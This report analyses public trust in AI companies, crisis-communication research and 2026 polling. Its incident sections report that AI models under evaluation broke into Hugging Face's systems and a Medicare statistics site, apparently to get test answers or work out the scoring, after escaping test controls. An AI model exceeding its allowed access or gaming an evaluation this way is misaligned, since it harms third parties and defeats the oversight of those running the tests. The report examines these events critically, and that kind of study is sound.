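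Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The control group averaged 8.5. The table shows how much each text changed that rating.

| | Scientist | Journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text mattered a great deal, but the speaker hardly mattered. Brodeur and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the scientist and the journalist on only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI. With so many comparisons, that difference (P = 0.036) could easily be due to chance. They also cite a 2019 experiment on home heating by Hafner and colleagues, in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference.

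The experiment gives AI executives little reason to be reassured. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither speaker stood to gain from being believed, whereas the main reason people give for doubting AI companies is their financial interest. The claims were also about electricity use, which other people can measure. Listeners probably depend more on the speaker when a claim is about an event that has never happened.

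The experiment gives some evidence against the charge that warnings about AI are advertising, at least when the subject is electricity bills. The negative texts lowered people's stated intention to use AI by 9.3 points, and the positive texts made them more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. Warnings about how capable AI is might have a different effect, because they could make a chatbot seem more impressive, which a text about electricity bills doesn't do.

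Neither Brodeur and colleagues nor the experiments on fear and on extinction headlines varied who gave a warning of catastrophe. A direct test would give all participants the same paragraph on loss of control and attribute it at random to the head of an AI company, a university scientist with no shares, a government official or an employee who had just resigned. Half the participants could also read what the speaker stood to gain. This would show whether people treat an executive's warning as an admission, and whether they still do so after reading about the executive's financial interest.

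### The precedents of GM food and vaccines

Scientific agreement doesn't protect a technology from distrust. IPS Journal compares AI with genetically modified food, which 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered safe. Only 37% of the American public agreed in 2014, and 27% in 2020. The 2020 survey let people answer that they didn't know enough, and about a third did. This makes the fall smaller than it looks, but the gap between scientists and the public is large in either year.

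Vaccines started with more public trust than AI. In 2001, 64% of Americans thought it extremely important that parents vaccinate their children, but by 2024 only 40% did. IPS Journal attributes the decline more to falling trust in institutions than to new evidence about vaccines. Many sceptics believe that drug companies put profit before safety, that the industry has captured its regulators and that nobody reports side effects honestly. Comments under interviews with Altman express most of the same suspicions about AI companies.

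GM seed companies and vaccine makers told the public that their products were safe, and people who distrusted them became more afraid. AI companies instead say that their products could be catastrophic, so someone who distrusts them can conclude either that the danger is hype or that it is real and the companies can't be trusted to manage it. The GM and vaccine cases offer little guide to which conclusion people will draw, but they are a much better guide to how people will react when AI companies announce that the problem is solved.

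## What should a leader say after an AI incident?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had to explain incidents involving their own AI between July and September 2026. Almost no research covers how audiences react when a company's software breaks into someone else's computers. The closest evidence comes from research on plane crashes, drug side effects, chemical spills and political scandals, and much of it is about who gets blamed.

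### How people assign blame

Timothy Coombs, an American communication researcher, developed situational crisis communication theory to predict how badly a crisis will damage an organisation's reputation and which response will limit the damage. The theory starts from the idea that people look for causes when something bad and unexpected happens. If they decide the organisation could have controlled the cause, they get angry, think less of it and may stop buying from it. If they decide it couldn't, they tend to feel sympathy.

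Coombs sorts crises into three groups by how much blame the public usually assigns.

| Type of crisis | Examples | Blame | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, product tampering, false rumour | Very little | Information and concern for those affected; denial if a rumour is false |
| Accident | Equipment failure, product fault with a technical cause | Some | Explain that the organisation didn't intend the harm or couldn't control the cause |
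| Preventable | Human error, deliberate misconduct | A great deal | Full apology, compensation |

People blame an organisation more if it has had a similar crisis before or has a record of treating people badly. An accident then does as much damage as a preventable crisis and needs the same response. AI companies start at this disadvantage because most Americans already distrust the companies' leaders.

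Under Coombs's theory of crisis communication, an organisation should first tell people how to protect themselves, then explain what happened, say how it will prevent a repeat and express concern for the victims. It should do this before trying to repair its reputation. Coombs treats concern as separate from an admission of guilt, so a leader can express it before the legal review is finished.

He also warns against overreacting. A full apology for a simple accident costs more than an explanation without better protecting the organisation's reputation. It can also make people suspect the accident was worse than they had thought.

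Incidents involving AI agents are hard to classify as technical failures or human error. The software bug that exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles in 2023 was plainly a technical accident. But if an agent breaks into another company's systems during a test, the developer can call it a technical failure because the model did something nobody asked it to do, while a critic can call it human error because employees switched off safeguards and failed to seal the test environment. Both descriptions can be true, but the theory recommends an explanation for a technical failure and an apology for human error. Coombs expects the news media to settle such disputes in most cases, because most people learn about a crisis from the news and adopt its description.

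A leader's choice of words matters much less to an organisation's reputation than whether people think the organisation caused the harm. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined 35 investigations from 24 studies. Reputation had a correlation of −0.54 with blame, but only 0.23 with matching the response to the crisis. Squaring these correlations shows that blame accounts for about 29% of the variation in reputation and matching the response for about 5%.

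The benefit of matching also varied with the type of crisis, the people in the sample and the story they read. In his reply, *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs accepts that the theory has limits and that other guidance works better in some situations. The theory is most useful to AI companies for predicting how much blame they will face.

### The CDC's six principles

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote its guidance on crisis and emergency risk communication mainly to protect people's health, not an organisation's reputation. It has six principles:

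1. Be first. People tend to hold on to the first account they hear.
2. Be right. Say what you know, what you don't know and what you are doing to find out.
3. Be credible. Tell the truth, including the embarrassing parts.
4. Express empathy. Acknowledge what people are going through before you explain the technical details.
5. Promote action. Give people something useful to do, which also helps them feel less helpless.
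6. Show respect. Don't talk down to people or dismiss their worries.

The first two principles are in tension because people usually start asking questions before the facts are known. The CDC advises speaking early and being open about what is not yet known. The vaccine trial that Gretton and Mastroianni described gives this some support, since early candour limited a later loss of trust.

The principles transfer fairly well to AI incidents, apart from the fifth. In an outbreak, a health official can tell millions of people to boil their water. When an AI agent has entered a company's servers, most of the public has nothing to do, but the company needs to change its passwords and find out what the agent touched. It may not know this until the developer tells it, so being first means telling the victim quickly and before anyone else.

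### Disclosing bad news before others do

Lawyers use "stealing thunder" to mean revealing damaging evidence about their own client before the other side can. Psychologists have borrowed the term to describe organisations and public figures reporting their own failures.

Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, ran six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about a politician who had accepted money from a banned donor, or a doctor whose patient had suffered after surgery. Some learned of the failure from a third party and others from the politician or doctor himself. Across the six experiments, confessing first made him seem slightly more trustworthy (r = 0.13), credible (0.09) and expert (0.08).

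In the main experiment, with 201 students, the politician's average trustworthiness rating was 3.76 out of 9 when a committee exposed him and 4.75 when he confessed. It rose to 5.63 when he also explained why he was confessing, and to 5.73 when he instead explained how his team had found the problem. Giving both explanations worked no better than giving one.

These explanations require no further facts about the failure, so they are particularly useful to a company that is still investigating. However, their benefit is less certain than that of confessing. The paper reports the same effect on trustworthiness for both, 0.13, but the test statistic for adding an explanation is only about half as large (3.6 against 7.0), so the true effect is probably about half as large too. The explanations also had no reliable effect on how expert the speaker seemed.

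In *Softening the Blow*, Fennis and Stroebe (2013) tested whether a company benefits from disclosing its own bad news. They told 65 Dutch students that a cholesterol drug caused headaches, then offered them a free health-check CD from the drug's maker. 59% ordered the CD when the company had announced the side effect itself, compared with 13% when an outside agency had exposed it. A gap this large from so few people is probably an overestimate.

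Their other two experiments, with 71 and 74 students, also varied the company's reputation. In the first, a manufacturer had spilled chemicals into the Rhine. When the company already had a bad reputation, students rated its trustworthiness 2.83 out of 5 if it reported the spill itself and 2.31 if campaigners did. When it had a good reputation, it made no difference who reported the spill (2.77 and 2.78). The last experiment found a similar pattern for an insurer that had wrongly rejected claims. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that people don't expect honesty from a disreputable company, so they give it more credit for confessing.

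That should be encouraging for AI companies, which could easily surprise people. But in another study, *Weathering the crisis* (2016), early disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was trying to persuade them. Many people already suspect AI companies of using warnings to advertise their products, and an announcement that a model has done something unprecedented and dangerous could look like another advertisement. None of these experiments tested such an announcement.

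The chance of getting caught also matters. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research in which people who confessed seemed more credible if nobody else was likely to discover what they did. A company that discloses a breach that outsiders were unlikely to find should therefore seem more credible than one that discloses a breach the day before a newspaper reports it.

### Apologies, repairs and shifting blame

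An apology may help less than fixing the problem. In *Making Peace or Holding a Grudge?*, Wu and Cui (2019) ran an experiment with 800 people about an information-security crisis, which is closer to an AI incident than a plane crash or a chemical spill is. Compensation and corrective action won more forgiveness than symbolic responses such as an apology, perhaps because they cost the company more.

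Denial sometimes repairs trust better than an apology, even when there is strong evidence of guilt. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) found this when they tested responses from a company accused of corruption (*Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*). An earlier study by the psychologist Peter Kim and colleagues helps explain the result. They found that an apology restored trust better after a failure of competence, while a denial worked better after an accusation of dishonesty. People seem to accept that an incompetent person can improve, but they seem to take one dishonest act as a sign of character.

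Apart from the ethics of lying, denial is a poor strategy for an AI company because computer systems keep logs, the victim has its own copies, and outside investigators may publish what they find. A denial that works during an experiment could do far more damage when the logs come out.

An apology can help when a model escapes a test environment and its developer looks incompetent. It may do little to repair the developer's reputation if the developer knew about the escape and said nothing, because that looks dishonest.

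Blaming someone else doesn't seem to help leaders much either. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022), which used survey experiments on American elected executives, found that those who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they seemed like better leaders. Party loyalty protected legislators in other experiments, where only people from the other party punished them for blaming their opponents, but AI executives don't have that protection.

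The way a company responds matters outside Western countries too. In *Audience-Oriented Approach to Crisis Communication*, Lee (2004) gave 385 people in Hong Kong versions of a story about a plane crash, varying the cause and the airline's response. The responses included blaming others, saying nothing, apologising and paying compensation. Both the cause and the response affected how much responsibility people assigned to the airline and how much they trusted it.

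An AI company can also blame its model, an option airlines don't have. Headlines about an AI that "went rogue" do this for the company. But the company built the model, so blaming it is more like blaming a faulty engine than blaming a careless supplier. Verb choice probably has little effect on whom people blame, as the experiment by Hou and colleagues suggested.

### False reassurance about British beef

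Britain's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, shows what can happen when officials reassure people about a risk they don't yet understand. Vets identified the disease in cattle in 1986. In 1989 a government working party judged it "most unlikely" to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgement was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

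On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of a new, fatal brain disease in ten young people. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

Lord Phillips's official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote and worried most about causing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake because it left the public feeling betrayed when the news changed.

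Part of the problem was that officials often called beef safe when they meant it was safe as long as slaughterhouses removed the parts most likely to carry the infection. Many people understood them to mean that BSE couldn't infect humans. Inspectors later found that some slaughterhouses hadn't removed those parts properly, so even the narrower claim was unreliable.

Statements about AI safety can have the same gap. "Our models are safe to test" usually means they are safe if isolation, monitoring and access controls all work. A leader who says which controls the claim depends on will sound less reassuring, but will have less to retract if one fails.

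BSE is a single case, and other factors, such as newspaper coverage and the horror of the disease, also reduced trust. The comparison best fits officials who vouch for something they haven't checked.

### The disclosures of 2026

The table shows the three best-documented disclosures. The July dates for Hugging Face come from *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), and the Medicare dates come from *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure at the time.

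| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations | OpenAI and Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | From April | 18 June |
| When the company knew | 19 July | By 30 July | August |
| How the company disclosed it | Told Hugging Face on 20 July; blog post on 21 July | Public disclosure on 30 July | Email to a public address on 10 September; public apology weeks later |
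| Who told the public first | Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July; OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible | Anthropic | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, in late September |
| Cause given | Models under test, with some safeguards off, got past the network controls | Misconfigured tests | A model looking for answers during an evaluation |
| Remedy offered | Tighter controls, a joint investigation, outside reviewers, access to a restricted cyber programme | A halt to external cyber tests and a pause in riskier training | Immediate notice in future, a review of past tests, more monitoring |

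Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August. Google confirmed an incident in September, after a press report. On timing alone, Meta did better, because the experiments found an advantage in speaking first.

Anthropic's disclosure was well timed in that it came before any outsider had exposed the breaches. But it also came nine days after OpenAI's, when journalists had good reason to ask every AI company about similar cases, so readers may have given it less credit. By calling the tests misconfigured, Anthropic also accepted that human error was part of the problem. Under Coombs's theory, human error is preventable and would call for an apology and compensation. The remedy in the table, which Anthropic described a month later, is corrective action, a type of response that did well in Wu and Cui's experiment.

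### OpenAI's first account

On 16 July Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without saying whose agent it was. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, but it told Hugging Face the next day and publicly admitted its part on 21 July. Although Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, OpenAI's statement counts as an early admission of the cause because no one else had publicly named its models.

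The post's title is much less frank. OpenAI (2026) called it "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which doesn't mention that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Some news reports later described the attack as a joint experiment, and the title probably made that mistake more likely. Altman's statement, which Fatimah (2026) quotes in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, was similar: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models."

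The post thanks Hugging Face but doesn't apologise to it. It explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. In Coombs's terms, this explanation fits an accident. But *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that cybersecurity experts suspected human error, because OpenAI hadn't fully isolated the test. Even if the public accepted that it was an accident, the industry's poor reputation would increase the blame. The theory therefore favours an apology and compensation.

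OpenAI offered to help Hugging Face and to give it access to a restricted programme for using OpenAI's models in cyber defence. Delangue wanted more, and asked for complete records of the agent's activity and $100 million in computing resources for the Hugging Face community. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the two companies had met and repeated that a technical report would follow.

The post also mixes an account of the incident with a warning to everyone else. OpenAI wrote that it expected such incidents to become more common and invited other defenders to apply for its cyber programme. The advice may well be sound, but a reader who already suspects AI companies of marketing would notice that the company responsible for the attack was recommending its own product.

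Pressure for details grew over the following days. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies wanted more information, that Brockman had avoided journalists' questions the day before, and that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report a few days later, Fortune noted that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post. OpenAI was responsible for the attack and had contributed to the report, but readers got much more information from Hugging Face than from OpenAI.

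OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first post. Its summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. This is clearer than the title of the July post.

OpenAI had also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine the models' behaviour and publish their findings. That was a good decision, because people distrust AI companies' accounts of themselves. It also led to a correction of OpenAI's explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI had written that "all evidence suggests" the models were fixated on solving the test, and that they had broken in to get the answers. METR concluded in its August report that the models seemed to be mainly trying to work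 out how the test was scored.

Most of the public wouldn't care about the difference, but it matters to researchers who want to prevent another attack. OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary, as the CDC advises, but "all evidence suggests" was still too strong for a cause that outside investigators had not yet examined.

No survey measured trust in OpenAI just before and just after the July post, so nobody can say whether the missing apology hurt the company or whether its speed helped. Engagious's dial tests used a description of the attack, not OpenAI's response.

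### The Medicare disclosure

In its update of 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed login details on other services, and that it hadn't identified anything else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI carefully noted that this was based on the review so far, but the review was far from finished. By October, it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The two numbers don't contradict each other, because the July figure covered a narrower kind of case, but someone who remembered only "a small number" could still feel misled.

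One of those organisations was Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. An OpenAI model had accessed non-public statistics there on 18 June. OpenAI found out in August and emailed a publicly available address on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. Australians first heard about it from their prime minister.

OpenAI could have earned unusual credit for this disclosure. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research that found a confession looks most honest when the problem might otherwise have stayed hidden. But the delay and the generic inbox made OpenAI's disclosure look close to concealment.

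Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Its employees had also thought of the breach as a "technical situation" and looked for technical contacts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Both reasons present the delay as poor judgement rather than dishonesty. If Kim's findings apply, an apology should work better here than it would for dishonesty, provided that Australians believe the explanation.

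He concluded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". The experiments on confession suggest what such a message could contain. In August, OpenAI might have written to ministers and to Medicare's security team:

"While checking old tests, we found that one of our models entered a Medicare statistics site on 18 June. We don't yet know everything it accessed. We're telling you now so you can check your own records, and we'll send you our findings by Friday."

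This message explains how OpenAI found the breach and why it is writing to the victim, without claiming to know more than it does. It also gives the victim something to do.

Kwon's response at the hearing was much closer to what the theory recommends. "I want to begin with an apology," he said, and he called the company's response "not good enough". Because OpenAI had already had the Hugging Face attack, Coombs's rule on repeated crises supports a full apology even if the breach was an accident. Kwon also described corrective action, including alarms during tests and a review of tests going back to November 2025. He could also point to a result, since the week before, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

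Two of his remarks were less wise. He called the breach accidental and "not super-sophisticated", perhaps to calm people, but this also implies that OpenAI could have prevented it or that the government's defences were weak. He then suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is reasonable, but coming from the company whose agent got in, it fits poorly with the CDC's principle of showing respect.

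Altman declined to appear. *Crisis leadership*, an analysis of more than 30 crises, advises chief executives to step forward to revise earlier statements or when people question the organisation's integrity. Both conditions applied in Sydney. The Straits Times said that Kwon's seniority showed OpenAI took the matter seriously, but that Altman would have drawn more coverage and done more to persuade the public. More coverage doesn't always help an unpopular executive, and case studies can't show what would have happened if he had come.

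The available polling doesn't show whether Kwon's apology worked. A JWS Research survey found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, but it took place in August, before they knew about the breach. Researchers could test the apology by showing each participant only one of three messages (Kwon's apology, his explanation or his list of new safeguards), then asking how much they trust OpenAI to report the next incident.

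### How Australian officials spoke

Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in alerting the government. Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the parliamentary committee on AI, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Neither treated it as a reason to shut out AI companies. This may be because the government, according to The Straits Times, wants American AI companies to invest in Australia.

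The government was the victim, so Coombs's theory predicts that the public will assign it little blame. But it ran the portal and hadn't detected the intrusion. If voters come to see weak security as the cause, the government moves into the preventable group. The government announced a task force on the breaches and a review of its own computer systems, which is more useful than criticising OpenAI alone. Miller and Reeves' experiments suggest that a leader who openly accepted a share of the blame would lose less support than one who blamed only others. However, their participants were judging American political executives, and an outside company with a clear role in the breach is more convincing to blame than a political rival.

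Most Australians would first have wanted to know whether anyone had seen their health records. OpenAI said its model had accessed no personal health records or other sensitive data. The government had good reason to check this claim before repeating it as its own, since the BSE inquiry showed how long people remember an official assurance that turns out to be wrong.

The government's timing is harder to judge. Albanese went public about two weeks after OpenAI's email. Some of that time may have gone to getting the message from a generic inbox to someone who understood it, and some to checking the claim. Officials who criticise a company for waiting until it had the facts will face the same choice, though two weeks is much shorter than the 12 weeks that had already passed.

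Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI. Kwon said OpenAI would support such a law because it would set "clear expectations". A company that reports an incident because the law requires it may get less credit for honesty than one that volunteers the news. But for an agency such as Services Australia, which did not know it needed to check its systems, hearing sooner matters more than whether the report was voluntary.

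## Have leaders' warnings changed public opinion?

Amodei published his call to slow AI development on 12 September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation. The Straits Times reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but the warnings clearly reached a large audience. It is harder to say whether they changed anyone's mind, because most Americans were already worried about AI.

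### Concern jumped in 2023

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table shows the percentage who said they were more concerned, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
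| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, Altman testified to the Senate, and the heads of three AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Because ChatGPT spread in the same months that leaders gave these warnings, an annual poll can't separate their effects.

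The national figure has hardly moved since then, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Concern among people under 30 rose 16 points between 2024 and 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell 12 points between 2023 and 2026. A warning that frightened everyone equally wouldn't produce this pattern. Young people may be thinking about work. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years rose from 61% to 73% in two years. That rise is consistent with Amodei's 2025 forecast about entry-level office jobs, but also with what many young people may have seen while looking for such jobs.

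Commentators have read more into these numbers than they can support. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) describes scepticism as "skyrocketing", although it had been flat for three years among adults as a whole. The article also blames the industry's "fearmongering", among other things, but the Pew question doesn't ask people why they feel as they do.

### The polls of September 2026

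Pew's latest survey took place in June, before Amodei's September essay and the attack on Hugging Face. For the autumn, the best comparisons come from questions pollsters asked both before and after those events.

Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in March said AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the September figure. YouGov (2026) provides a poll result on the pace of AI from the start of June, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) provides AP-NORC's from late September.

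| Answer | Pollster | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| AI has a negative effect on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, then AP-NORC | 65% (May–June 2026) | 64% |
| I would oppose a new data centre in my community | Quinnipiac | 65% (March 2026) | 72% |

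Only the last row shows a clear change in 2026. The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the series began in March, but a three-point rise between two polls of about 1,300 people could easily be chance. Even if the rise was real and came entirely from the 69% who had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, the figure for that group would have risen by only about four points.

The row on pace compares figures from two pollsters, which is risky. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* reports another YouGov poll from May in which 71% said AI was moving too quickly. Comparing that figure with AP-NORC's 64% would suggest that the warnings had calmed people down.

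Some evidence suggests that concern has risen. YouGov polled Americans again on 18–21 September and published the results under the title *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Concern may have risen on some questions while staying flat on others. Quinnipiac's finding that 73% were concerned about human survival comes from a single poll, so it can't show whether concern has changed.

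The warnings also had limited room to change opinion. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. When most people already favor caution, a question about whether to be careful will not detect someone moving from mild unease to real alarm.

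People who favour caution may disagree about how much they want. Nearly eight in ten told Quinnipiac they would slow or stop AI development, a figure that combines two very different policies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, which is closer to what Amodei proposed.

### Why the timing can't settle the cause

The polls don't show that the September warnings had a large effect, but they can't rule one out. At the same time, Trump was telling the public that America had to win the AI race, which could have offset part of the effect of Amodei's message. A rise in public concern would be just as hard to interpret, because people were also hearing about AI agents breaking into computers, possible layoffs, and data centres that pushed up electricity bills.

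The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has better data on change because it interviewed the same 1,241 Americans twice, in February–March and June–July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months. There was no statistically significant change in the share who expected AI to be bad for the country (42% to 39%) or the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (65% to 68%).

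So a panel of this size can detect a large change in opinion. The change it detected was about buildings near people's homes, not AI in general. The timing also limits what we can learn about warnings. The second wave followed Amodei's January essay but ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

Later poll results have even more possible explanations besides leaders' warnings. In *AI's four colliding crises*, Pandey (2026) groups executives' warnings with the security incidents as parts of a single "safety crisis". In the weeks that followed, technology shares fell, Nvidia's chief executive was ousted and the midterm elections took place.

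Other countries could serve as a rough comparison, since a speech at the United Nations is more likely to reach people there than a local American dispute over a data centre. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that concern is lower than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked. One measurement per country can't show whether the warnings raised concern there. To find out, Pew would have to repeat the question in countries where the warnings got heavy coverage and in countries where they got little.

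### An experiment that could show an effect

Before an AI executive's next major speech, researchers could survey a large panel about AI. They would then pay a random half to watch the speech and the other half to watch something of the same length on another subject. Both groups would live through the same layoffs, incidents and elections, so those events would be unlikely to explain a difference in their later answers.

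Some people asked to watch the speech wouldn't, and some in the comparison group would see it anyway. Suppose 70% of those asked and 10% of the comparison group watch it. If the speech raises support for a slowdown by five points among those who see it, the two groups would differ by 0.6 × 5, or three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group, far more than any of the September polls included.

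The researchers should survey participants again after two months and include a question about the most important problem facing the country. The experiment would still miss the speech's effect on people who hear about it from a friend or a headline, because people in both groups could hear about it that way. Randomising whole towns, and running local advertisements with the warning in some but not others, would capture more of this effect but cost much more.

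### Worried about AI, but voting on what?

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation found that AI ranked low among the problems people cared about, although concern about AI was already high. Most of the polls above measure only concern, so they can't show whether AI has since become a higher priority.

A ranking of public fears can also mislead. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that AI entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time in Chapman University's annual survey, conducted in April 2026. Harm to politics from AI ranked third (51.9% were afraid or very afraid of it) and harm to the economy seventh (49.7%). But Chapman had never included specific questions about AI before, so these fears couldn't have made the list in earlier years. The survey also ranks fears by how many people have them, so it doesn't show which fear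 matters most to people.

The November 2026 elections are better evidence that AI had become an issue people act on. Few campaigns would have addressed it a year and a half earlier. Pandey reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state measures, and that politicians linked to the facilities, including Texas governor Greg Abbott, lost their seats. Democrats won control of Congress and plan a series of AI bills.

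But these votes are weak evidence of what people think about catastrophic risk. Someone who votes against a data centre may want cheaper electricity and a quiet street, and have no opinion about whether AI could escape human control. The measures also appeared only where somebody cared enough to put them on the ballot, and Abbott's opponents had many other complaints about him. AI was a more prominent issue in November 2026 than in June 2025, at least in places with data centres, but the elections don't show how it ranked against the cost of living or how much the executives' warnings contributed.

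Some worried people see no way to act. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver worries that self-driving trucks will take his job and brings up *Terminator* unprompted. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he says. He would count as concerned in any of these polls, but another warning might do little to get him to act, as Witte's model would predict.

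### Good for me, bad for the country

In an October 2026 Harris Poll for Just Capital, people rated AI's effect on themselves as net positive, which seems to contradict more negative surveys. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a month earlier, only 11% called AI positive for society.

Both results can be right. A nurse who saves an hour a day on paperwork can say that AI has been good for her and still think it is bad for the country. "Net positive" means only that positive answers outnumbered negative ones, so a large minority could still be worried. The Annenberg surveys show a similar gap on jobs. In the spring, 41% of employed people were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, while in the summer 58% of all adults expected AI to be bad for employment in general.

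The distinction between self and society doesn't explain everything, because 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives. But that question was about the future, and someone who is happy with a chatbot today may still fear what comes next. Warnings from AI leaders are mostly about the future and about everyone, so people's answers about how AI affects them now should be the last to change in response.

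Many people are also hopeful about particular uses of AI even though they are pessimistic about it overall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 57% of respondents expected AI to help medical research, but only 17% thought it would be good for the country overall. This suggests that Amodei's readers can believe both his predictions of medical cures and his warnings about AI's dangers.

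### Why AI hadn't divided voters

Unlike immigration and climate change, AI mostly didn't split American voters by party in late 2024. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024.

Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The third called the future uncertain and promised some of each. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before saying whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions.

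Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted intervention | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle claims that politicising AI reduces the potential to mobilise people, which is true of the optimistic and balanced statements but not of the warning. The warning made people more likely to want government action, but no more willing to sign something. Willingness also predicted action poorly, since only about 3% of the whole sample signed.

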